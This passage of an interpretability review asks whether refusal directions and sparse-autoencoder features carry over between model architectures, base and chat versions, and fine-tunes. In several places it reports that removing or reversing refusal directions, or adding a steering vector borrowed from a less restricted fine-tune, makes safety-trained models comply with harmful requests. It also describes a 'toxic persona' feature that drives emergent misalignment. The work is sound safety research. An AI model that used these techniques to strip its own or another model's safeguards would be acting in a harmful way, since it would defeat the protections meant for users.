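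This weakens the transfer evidence. Two directions in a cone can be at right angles and still both control refusal, so a transferred direction can succeed without matching the target model's own refusal direction. Even if the mean differences in two models line up, the other directions in their cones may not.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because removing one changes what later layers write along the other. They therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. To compare two models fully, someone would have to test whether each of these directions in one model has a counterpart in the other. Nobody has done this for the architectures above.

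The angles between refusal and other directions also seem to differ across architectures. Role-play jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, shift its activations along a separate persona direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this direction had cosines of 0.65 and 0.74 with refusal in the residual streams of the transformers Llama and Mistral, but −0.30, −0.30 and −0.49 in the layer outputs of Falcon-Mamba, Falcon3-Mamba and RWKV-6. A rotation preserves angles, so no rotation could map both directions exactly from one group to the other. Part of this difference comes from where they measured, since the cosines in the transformers' attention outputs were close to zero, but these are still higher than the negative values in the other three models.

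*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Its analysis with sparse autoencoders also found a core of features that the different kinds share, along with features specific to each kind that shape how the model words its refusal. A possible compromise is that the shared core transfers between models and the specific features don't.

Even one model may not encode refusal in the same way for every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared refusal directions in English with those in less common languages. The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction at the layer where the researchers computed the directions, and it had almost no effect on refusal in English. But the Bashkir refusal signal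 was strongest several layers later, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a refusal signal at another layer. The same could happen when comparing two models.

### How far to trust the result

The choice of fitting prompts is the biggest weakness in the claim that different architectures share one representation of refusal. Fitting the map on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did for other concepts, would remove most of this weakness. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports that refusal transferred across eight pairs of models using only harmless prompts in the target model, but applies the word "universal" only to the kinds of model tested.

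Even a map fitted on neutral text couldn't show that two representations are identical. Sadeghi and Becker note that such a map tests a direction's effect in the target model, and effects can be similar even when the representations differ.

The judge, Llama Guard, is a smaller problem. Two people independently labelled 300 replies without knowing which experiment each came from, and they agreed on 89% of them. Llama Guard's individual verdicts were available for 97 replies from Falcon-Mamba, and 94.8% of those verdicts matched the human consensus. All five errors counted a safe reply as a successful attack.

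Bosco and Srinivasan point out that such errors make their defence look weaker than it is. In the removal experiments, however, the same errors would make the effect of removing a direction look larger. The low figures for random directions in Falcon-Mamba suggest that this bias is small there, and it can't plausibly explain a rise from 10.5% to 36.5%. Bosco and Srinivasan had no individual verdicts for RWKV-6 and Zamba2, so they couldn't check how often the judge agreed with the raters on those models. The gap between judge and raters on RWKV-6 suggests that agreement may be worse there.

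## Do directions and features survive chat training and fine-tuning?

Most directions and features survive well enough that researchers can copy them unchanged from a base model into its chat or fine-tuned version. The main exceptions are models that later training changed unusually heavily, and a limited set of features that seem to appear only after chat training.

Copying a direction or feature from a base model to its fine-tuned version can work because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, with the axes of its activation space already set. Rotating those axes would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so it would not reduce the training loss. The width and number of layers also stay the same, as does the tokenizer, apart from a few added tokens.

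*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier evidence that fine-tuned weights stay close to the base weights, that the changes tend to concentrate in the upper layers, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities. But a fine-tuned model can keep the base model's directions and still use them differently, so transfer has to be tested for each pair of models.

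### The first tests of sparse autoencoders

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of base and chat models, then applied each SAE to the other model. They scored each SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the prediction loss rose.

Mistral-7B's chat version has a loss of 1.70 on ordinary text. The loss rose to 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE and to 1.80 with the base model's SAE, although the base SAE needed more active features per token (126 against 101). Transfer worked less well in the other direction, where the chat SAE added 0.28 to the base model's loss and the base model's own SAE added 0.12. SAEs also transferred well for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

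These figures leave out unusually large activations, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. These outliers occur on less than 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks and the marker that opens every text. Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by training Mistral's base SAE further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE. The further-trained SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the new one, including the outliers, and with fewer active features. They didn't check whether its features were still as easy to interpret.

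The clearest failure was in Gemma 1 2B, where SAEs didn't transfer between the base and chat versions at all. Kissane and colleagues suggest this is because chat training changed that model's weights much more than it changed the other models' weights.

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for specific tasks. They took existing SAEs for the base versions of Mistral-7B and the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma and applied them, without further training, to versions fine-tuned on mathematics (Mistral) and Python code (Gemma).

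| Model | Loss added by the base SAE | Variation explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.15 | 68% | 83 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.16 | 58% | 90 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 0.51 | 97% | 54 |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 4.21 | below zero | 85 |

In the Python model, the SAE's error was about 11 times the total variation in the activations, so predicting the average activation every time would have been far more accurate. The Python model came from Gemma's chat version, where Kissane and colleagues had already found that base SAEs fail, so this result doesn't show that training on code is especially disruptive.

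Cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text would have predicted both outcomes. It averaged 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. The comparison is meaningful because a base model and its fine-tuned version share axes. Two pairs are too few to establish a threshold, but the check takes little enough compute to run before reusing any direction.

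The results for individual features were similar. For each feature, Kutsyk and colleagues correlated its strength across tokens in the base model with its strength in the fine-tuned model. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8, so a few may have survived even though the SAE as a whole failed. Kutsyk and colleagues caution that this could be noise.

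They also compared which output tokens each feature promotes in the two models and found similarities of 0.95 or more, even in Gemma. They later added a correction noting that the test uses the same decoder direction for both models, so it mainly shows that their output layers are alike. It can't show whether the fine-tuned model still writes the concept along that direction.

### Refusal in Gemma 2

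How well an SAE reconstructs web text on average is weak evidence of how well it captures refusal, which web text rarely involves. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested refusal directly in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the chat model's refusal direction with its reconstruction by an SAE trained on the base model, and found a cosine similarity of 0.86 (an angle of about 31 degrees). After they trained the SAE further on chat conversations, without changing the model, the similarity was 0.98 (about 11 degrees).

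Most of the chat model's refusal direction can therefore be built from features the SAE learned on the base model. Yeo and colleagues don't report how well the SAE reconstructs an unrelated direction, so it is unclear how much of the 0.86 is specific to refusal.

The base SAE also looks better on their loss figures than it should. A common score is the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

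where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ the normal loss. Deleting an entire activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores close to 1. For Mistral's chat model, where the zeroed loss is 10.37, a reconstruction that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.70 would still recover 88%.

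On Gemma's own replies to ordinary instructions, the base SAE recovered 98–99% and the further-trained one 100%. The base SAE added 0.13–0.18 to a loss of 0.30, about five times as much as the 0.02–0.04 added by the further-trained one. Yeo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their purposes because they looked for refusal features in the prompts, but it would matter to anyone monitoring replies.

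Yeo and colleagues nevertheless changed the chat models' behavior by intervening on the base features. Reversing the sign of about 20 features close to the refusal direction made the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. Some of these features represented harm and others refusal. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability of refusal by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

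Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used base-model SAE features to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Gemma 2's chat version. When they kept the features' detectors but pushed along random features' directions, the method became much less effective and did more damage to predictions on ordinary text. So both the detectors and the directions still worked after chat training. However, the method was no better than fine-tuning and did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated questions.

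### Fine-tuned GPT-4o and pruned models

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a single SAE across many versions of a much larger model, GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code or give bad advice in one field can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained the SAE on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it to the post-trained model before and after this narrow fine-tuning.

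The researchers measured which of the SAE's 2.1 million features had become stronger after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and steered the model with the top 1,000. They kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. Adding one of these, called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

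The fine-tuned models therefore still used a direction that the SAE had learned from pre-training text, which shows that fine-tuning can produce a new behaviour by making an old feature more active. Wang and colleagues selected the ten features partly because they worked in both versions, so the result doesn't tell us what share of features survives.

Features can also survive the removal of many of a model's weights. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero, choosing weights that were small or received weak inputs. SAEs trained on the original models still worked on the pruned ones, though usually slightly less well than SAEs trained on the pruned models from scratch. Setting a quarter of the SAE's own weights to zero also left it comparable to a newly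 trained one. This kind of pruning is an easier test than fine-tuning because it involves no further training, so the model loses precision but cannot learn new features.

### Why a base SAE can't find what is new

An SAE trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of the base model's features. If chat training creates a new feature, the SAE will miss it or express it as a mixture of old ones. This may barely affect the loss on web text, since a feature that responds only to chat prompts is almost always inactive there.

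Crosscoders are meant to find such features. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2024, and Minder and colleagues used them to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at layer 13. The crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature $j$. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

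These formulas don't require the models to share weights or even an architecture, but a base model and its chat version are the easiest case.

If a feature is useful in both models, both of its decoder vectors should be long. If only the chat model has it, the base vector should shrink to nothing. This gives a score for each feature:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

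A score near 0.5 means that the feature is shared. Minder and colleagues call it chat-only above 0.9 and base-only below 0.1.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges for strength multiplied by vector length:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

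Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to the chat model's activation and 2 units to the base model's, along the same direction. For each model, training the crosscoder sets the contribution $x$ to minimise the squared error plus the penalty, $(x - a)^2 + \lambda x$, where $a$ is the true contribution. The minimum is at $x = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 4$, the chat contribution becomes 3 and the base contribution becomes 0. The feature then scores $\Delta = 1$ instead of the 0.8 that the true contributions would give, even though the base model has the concept.

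The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty doesn't favor shared features. One shared feature has a penalty of $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens have the same total penalty, $f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert$. The crosscoder can therefore split one concept into two "exclusive" features without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1, which is what such a split would produce.

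To detect both problems, they test whether a supposedly chat-only feature also helps to explain the base model. They find the multiple of the feature that best fits each model's activations,

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h(x)\rVert^2$$

and divide the base model's $\beta_j$ by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a genuine chat feature and near 1 for one that both models have equally.

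Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio separately on two parts of the activation. A ratio above 0.2 on the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage. In the example above, the crosscoder left 2 units unexplained in each model, so this ratio is 1. A ratio above 0.5 on the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct reveals decoupling.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature strengths in each batch of text, weighted by vector length, and sets the rest to zero. Long vectors are no longer penalized directly, so a weak base vector isn't driven to zero. Splitting a concept uses two of the available places instead of one, so training favors a shared feature.

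Both crosscoders used about 100 active features per token. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed the ratio tests, while most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 L1 features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest $\Delta$, and more of the BatchTopK features were genuinely chat-specific at every cutoff they tried. Crosscoders on Llama 3 models and on models trained with reinforcement learning gave similar results.

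An early claim that a concept is new in a chat model may therefore be an artefact if it rests on an L1 crosscoder. The artefact also appears in crosscoders that other researchers trained independently.

### What chat training seems to add

To check whether the new features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, or how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the real chat model. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of this gap over whole replies and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. In those first tokens, the half of the selected BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high $\Delta$ didn't identify the important features.

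The features that look new include several kinds of refusal trigger. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond when the user says something false, leaves out information the model needs, or asks for a summary or a reply of a particular length. One responds to questions about personal experience, with a strength of 57 when the user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?".

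Around 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate conversation turns. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed about as much of the gap between the two models as the more chat-specific half of the features did. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are strongest on the markers at the end of a prompt. The differences are concentrated on a few tokens that web text doesn't contain, which helps explain how a base SAE can work well on most text and still miss much of what distinguishes a chat model.

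Minder and colleagues can't tell whether these features are new concepts or old ones that chat training connected to new inputs. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, makes the related suggestion that base SAEs transfer because the same features stay relevant while the model changes how it uses them. Earlier work attributed the transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is an example of a feature whose use changed. If such changes are typical, features would transfer well as directions, but a threshold set on the base model could be wrong for the fine-tuned one.

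Crosscoders also miss part of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole replies, swapping in only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in the features did. So the list of new features is incomplete, and it comes mostly from the middle layers of small models.

### Exchanging refusal directions between three Llama models

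Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested copied directions more directly in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat, with its ordinary safety training, to two versions trained further against an adversary. The adversary disturbed the input embeddings in one version (embedding adversarial training) and the residual stream at layer 4 in the other (latent adversarial training, or LAT).

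They computed refusal directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions at layer 14. Then they ablated a direction from each model, either the model's own or one copied from another version, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. A lower refusal rate means the ablated direction controlled refusal more effectively.

| Model | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
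|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | (same) | 10.8% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | (same) |

Directions clearly transfer between these versions without a map. In two of these closely related models, a copied direction worked better than the native one, so the native direction is again not an upper bound. The gaps in those two models are much larger than sampling error. For the original model, the 95% confidence intervals are 17–24% with its own direction and 8–13% with the LAT model's.

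Abbas and colleagues attribute the strength of the LAT direction to a more concentrated representation of refusal. They compared activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts, and the two main axes of variation accounted for about 74% of the differences in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the model with embedding adversarial training. A direction from the LAT model may be a cleaner estimate of something that all three models share. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other effects of the training.

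They also conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction. The evidence is weak, because the refusal rates of 16.9% and 20.4% differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The comparison doesn't include a random direction, and it uses a single model for each kind of training, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

### Borrowing a direction from a more permissive version

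Copying can also supply a direction that researchers cannot compute in the target. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi audited 53 character traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they prompted the model for replies that showed it and replies that didn't, and took the mean difference.

This failed for one harmful trait in gpt-oss-20b, because the safety-trained model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector in a public fine-tune of the model that refuses much less, and added it to the original. The original model then showed the trait strongly on average, although scores varied widely between replies. Some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning, where it identified that it was heading toward harmful content and changed course.

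Adding a vector affects a model only through that model's later layers, so the original model's later layers must still have been able to turn this direction, or something close to it, into the behaviour. Safety training had stopped the model from producing the examples but had not removed this ability. Failing to extract a direction from a model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it, at least when a less restricted related model is available.

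The effect may not be specific to the trait. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length or vectors from shuffled labels, so they can't separate the trait's effect from the general effect of strong steering, which might weaken refusals by itself. They also used gpt-oss-20b, the model under test, to judge the replies. It broadly agreed with a separate judge on a third model's replies, but it could still be biased when grading its own. The researchers claim only that the borrowed vector influences behaviour, not that it is the original model's unique direction for the trait.

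## Do separately trained models learn the same sparse-autoencoder features?

Separately trained models share features, but it is hard to say how many, because two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can differ in more than half of their features. A feature found in one model but not in another may therefore be missing only from the second model's SAE.

"Learning the same features" can mean three things. Individual features may have counterparts, so that a feature for months in one model matches a feature for months in the other. The features may be arranged similarly, with related concepts close together in both models. Or one dictionary may describe several models' activations well. One of these can be true without the others. Two models could both have features for months and emotions but arrange them differently, and a dictionary trained on both models might describe their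 activations well even if dictionaries trained separately on each model look quite different.

### Pairing features by when they are active

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same web text through two models and recorded the strength of every SAE feature on every token. They then paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose strengths correlated best with its own. The method requires a shared tokenizer, so they compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama 3 lines.

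A feature's closest match in another model can still be a poor match, so Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation or padding, and pairs whose five most strongly activating tokens had no word in common. They also dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They then tested whether the surviving features are arranged similarly in both models, using the directions that represent the features (the decoder vectors). One test was SVCCA, which Chen and colleagues used to match layers, applied here to paired features instead of paired tokens. The other was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures the distance between every pair of features within each model and compares the rank order of those distances across the two models. Suppose the distances from dog to cat, dog to carburetor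 and cat to carburetor are 1, 5 and 6 in one model and 10, 40 and 45 in the other. The order is the same, so the RSA score is 1, although the two models use different scales and possibly different axes.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 for the paired features and 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave 0.195 and 0.0004. Both scores for the paired features are far above chance. SVCCA ignores stretching along the directions it keeps, so 0.70 means that a linear map could line up much of the two arrangements. The RSA score means that the distances between features agree only weakly, whereas they would all match if the arrangements differed only by a rotation. Noise may partly explain the weak agreement, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and so almost equally far apart.

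Features from two models can match well individually even when the two sets are arranged differently. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score, which measures how similarly the sets are arranged, of only about 0.03. Middle layers were the most similar, and the first layer of every model was no more similar than random.

They also compared groups of features, with each group covering one kind of concept. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of the original Gemma 2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. "Shuffled" means that they mixed up which features were paired within a group.

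| Concept | Pythia, paired | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, paired | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The pairing did clearly better than shuffling in every case except the countries group in Gemma, which had only 21 features and where the difference could be due to chance.

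These results describe the features that survived the filters, which are the ones most likely to match, and not the other 80%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, Lan and colleagues kept only 7% of the pairs, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The two SAEs also differed in size and design, so either the models or the SAEs could explain these results. The samples were small too. With 22,500 tokens for Gemma, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 appears about twice, which is too few for a meaningful correlation. Lan and colleagues report that changing the text and the number of tokens made little difference to their scores.

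Features also have counterparts in models without attention. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to compare transformers with Mamba models, which have a state-space design, and found that most features were similar. The mechanism that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text also had much the same structure in both. Unlike transformers, Mamba writes the information about a token into its running summary one position later.

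### Two SAEs of one model also disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. Because the SAEs take the same activations as input, their features can be compared directly by cosine similarity, without a map between activation spaces.

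Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If feature 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to features X and Y in the other SAE, and feature 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1, the algorithm matches 1 with Y and 2 with X, for a total of 1.65. Matching feature 1 with X, its most similar feature, would give a total of only 1.0. They ran the algorithm once on the directions that detect features and once on the directions that represent them. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

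SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The share of features without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest match in the other SAE was an unrelated feature for characters inside longer words. But on average, features shared by more SAEs had better descriptions.

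How much the features differ depends on how the SAEs were trained. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%. A figure for how many features two models share therefore means little without details of how the SAEs were trained.

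The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Similar reconstruction scores are therefore poor evidence that two SAEs have learned the same features.

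Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions and given enough data, an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that every best solution to the training problem has the same set of features. If several different sets are equally good, more data won't make the SAEs agree.

SAEs with different dictionary sizes can also learn different features from the same model. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one, which training rewards because fewer features are active. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues give this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and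 show that something similar happens in real SAEs. They trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, mostly using SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed them. Others repeated information it already had in a different form. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since no size seems to give a complete list of basic features. Two models could therefore both represent blue and square, yet a "blue square" feature in one model's SAE could have no counterpart in the other's.

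### What the disagreement means for comparing models

The disagreement between seeds may matter less than it appears from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they lie in regions of the activation space that reappear across seeds.

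Two SAEs can describe the same region of activation space without sharing any features. Suppose the region has three dimensions and one SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of perpendicular unit vectors, so either can rebuild any activation in the region. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so the two SAEs share no features by the rule of Paulo and Belrose.

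This fits the results of Lan and colleagues, who found similar arrangements of features even where many individual features had no match. It also means that a match between models is more informative than a mismatch, because a match appears despite two separate SAE trainings, while a mismatch could come from the models, the seeds, the dictionary sizes or the amount of data.

Random pairings show what to expect from unrelated features, and the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model, measured by the same rule, shows what to expect from counterparts. You can't compare the 20% of pairs that Lan and colleagues kept, using correlated activity and shared words, with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found using cosine similarity.

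Training SAEs from the same random seed can affect a comparison of their features. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they think this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma. The effect is probably smaller in their comparison because the two models have activations of different widths, but repeating it using SAEs with independent seeds would test this.

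### Turning one model's SAE into another's by formula

Chen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by carrying a whole SAE from a small model A to a larger model B. For each activation in B, they map it down to A, apply A's SAE, and map the result back up. Write the two maps as

$$h_A \approx M_\downarrow h_B + s_\downarrow, \qquad h_B \approx M_\uparrow h_A + s_\uparrow$$

In A, feature $i$ has strength $\sigma(e_i \cdot h_A + b_i)$. Substituting the downward map gives

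$$e_i \cdot (M_\downarrow h_B + s_\downarrow) + b_i = (M_\downarrow^\top e_i) \cdot h_B + (e_i \cdot s_\downarrow + b_i)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary SAE encoder for B. The upward map does the same for the decoder, so the three steps collapse into a new SAE with

$$e_i' = M_\downarrow^\top e_i, \quad b_i' = b_i + e_i \cdot s_\downarrow, \quad d_i' = M_\uparrow d_i, \quad b' = M_\uparrow b + s_\uparrow$$

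The detecting direction thus follows the rule for probes and the representing direction follows the rule for steering vectors, while the shifts change only the constants.

The table compares the original SAE in the smaller model with the transferred one in the larger model, before any further training. Unexplained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

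| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Loss added, original | Loss added, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but were not good enough to use as they are. In Gemma, the unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues say that an SAE trained on the larger model would be much better.

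Part of the problem is a limit on rank. Everything the transferred SAE reads or writes passes through the smaller model's narrower space, so however good the map is, the SAE can't access anything the larger model represents outside the limited set of dimensions the map covers.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE initialised with the transferred weights explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than one initialised with random weights. This includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run. The transferred features also changed direction less during training than randomly initialised ones, so many of them started close to their final directions.

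The saving depends on already having an SAE for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for Pythia-70M and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for Pythia-160M. If a team had to train the small SAE only for this purpose, the two runs together would take more compute than training the large one from scratch. The estimates also leave out the compute needed for the activations, and for small dictionaries the saving may be smaller than the compute needed for the maps.

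Starting from a transferred SAE probably also makes the two models' final SAEs more alike than training them independently would. This makes feature labels easier to reuse, but the similarity between the SAEs is then not independent evidence that the models learned the same features.

### Which features transfer best

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features for sentence structure transfer differently from features for meaning. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified features that were active in all versions as structural (such as one for the last comma in a list) and the rest as semantic (such as one for food).

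Chen and colleagues scored each feature by how strongly it pushed each model toward the actual next token, then correlated the scores of the original and transferred features over many tokens. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while some semantic features transferred very well and others badly. They suggest that larger models may use much of their extra space for more specific meanings, while keeping a similar core of structural features.

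This is plausible, but the sorting method is rough. The "semantic" group includes every feature missing from at least one version, so it probably contains more rare features, whose correlations are noisier. The score is also a correlation, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the feature.

A few case studies looked at what features do inside the model. Two features in GPT-2 small have large vectors that point mostly in directions with little effect on which token the model predicts, and they kept this property after transfer to GPT-2 medium. Another feature in the small model switches off a later attention head. It did the same in the larger model, but also switched on a different head.

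### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several models from the start. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one model encodes its activation into a shared list of features, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activation from the list. The method was built for vision models. In *SharedSAE* (2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues developed a version for language models and trained it on four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

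The four models have different tokenizers, so Ognev and colleagues first cut each text into stretches that end at the same place in all four. At the end of each stretch, every model's own encoder computes strengths for the shared features. If $a_m$ is the list of strengths from model $m$, the SAE keeps the 128 features with the highest values in

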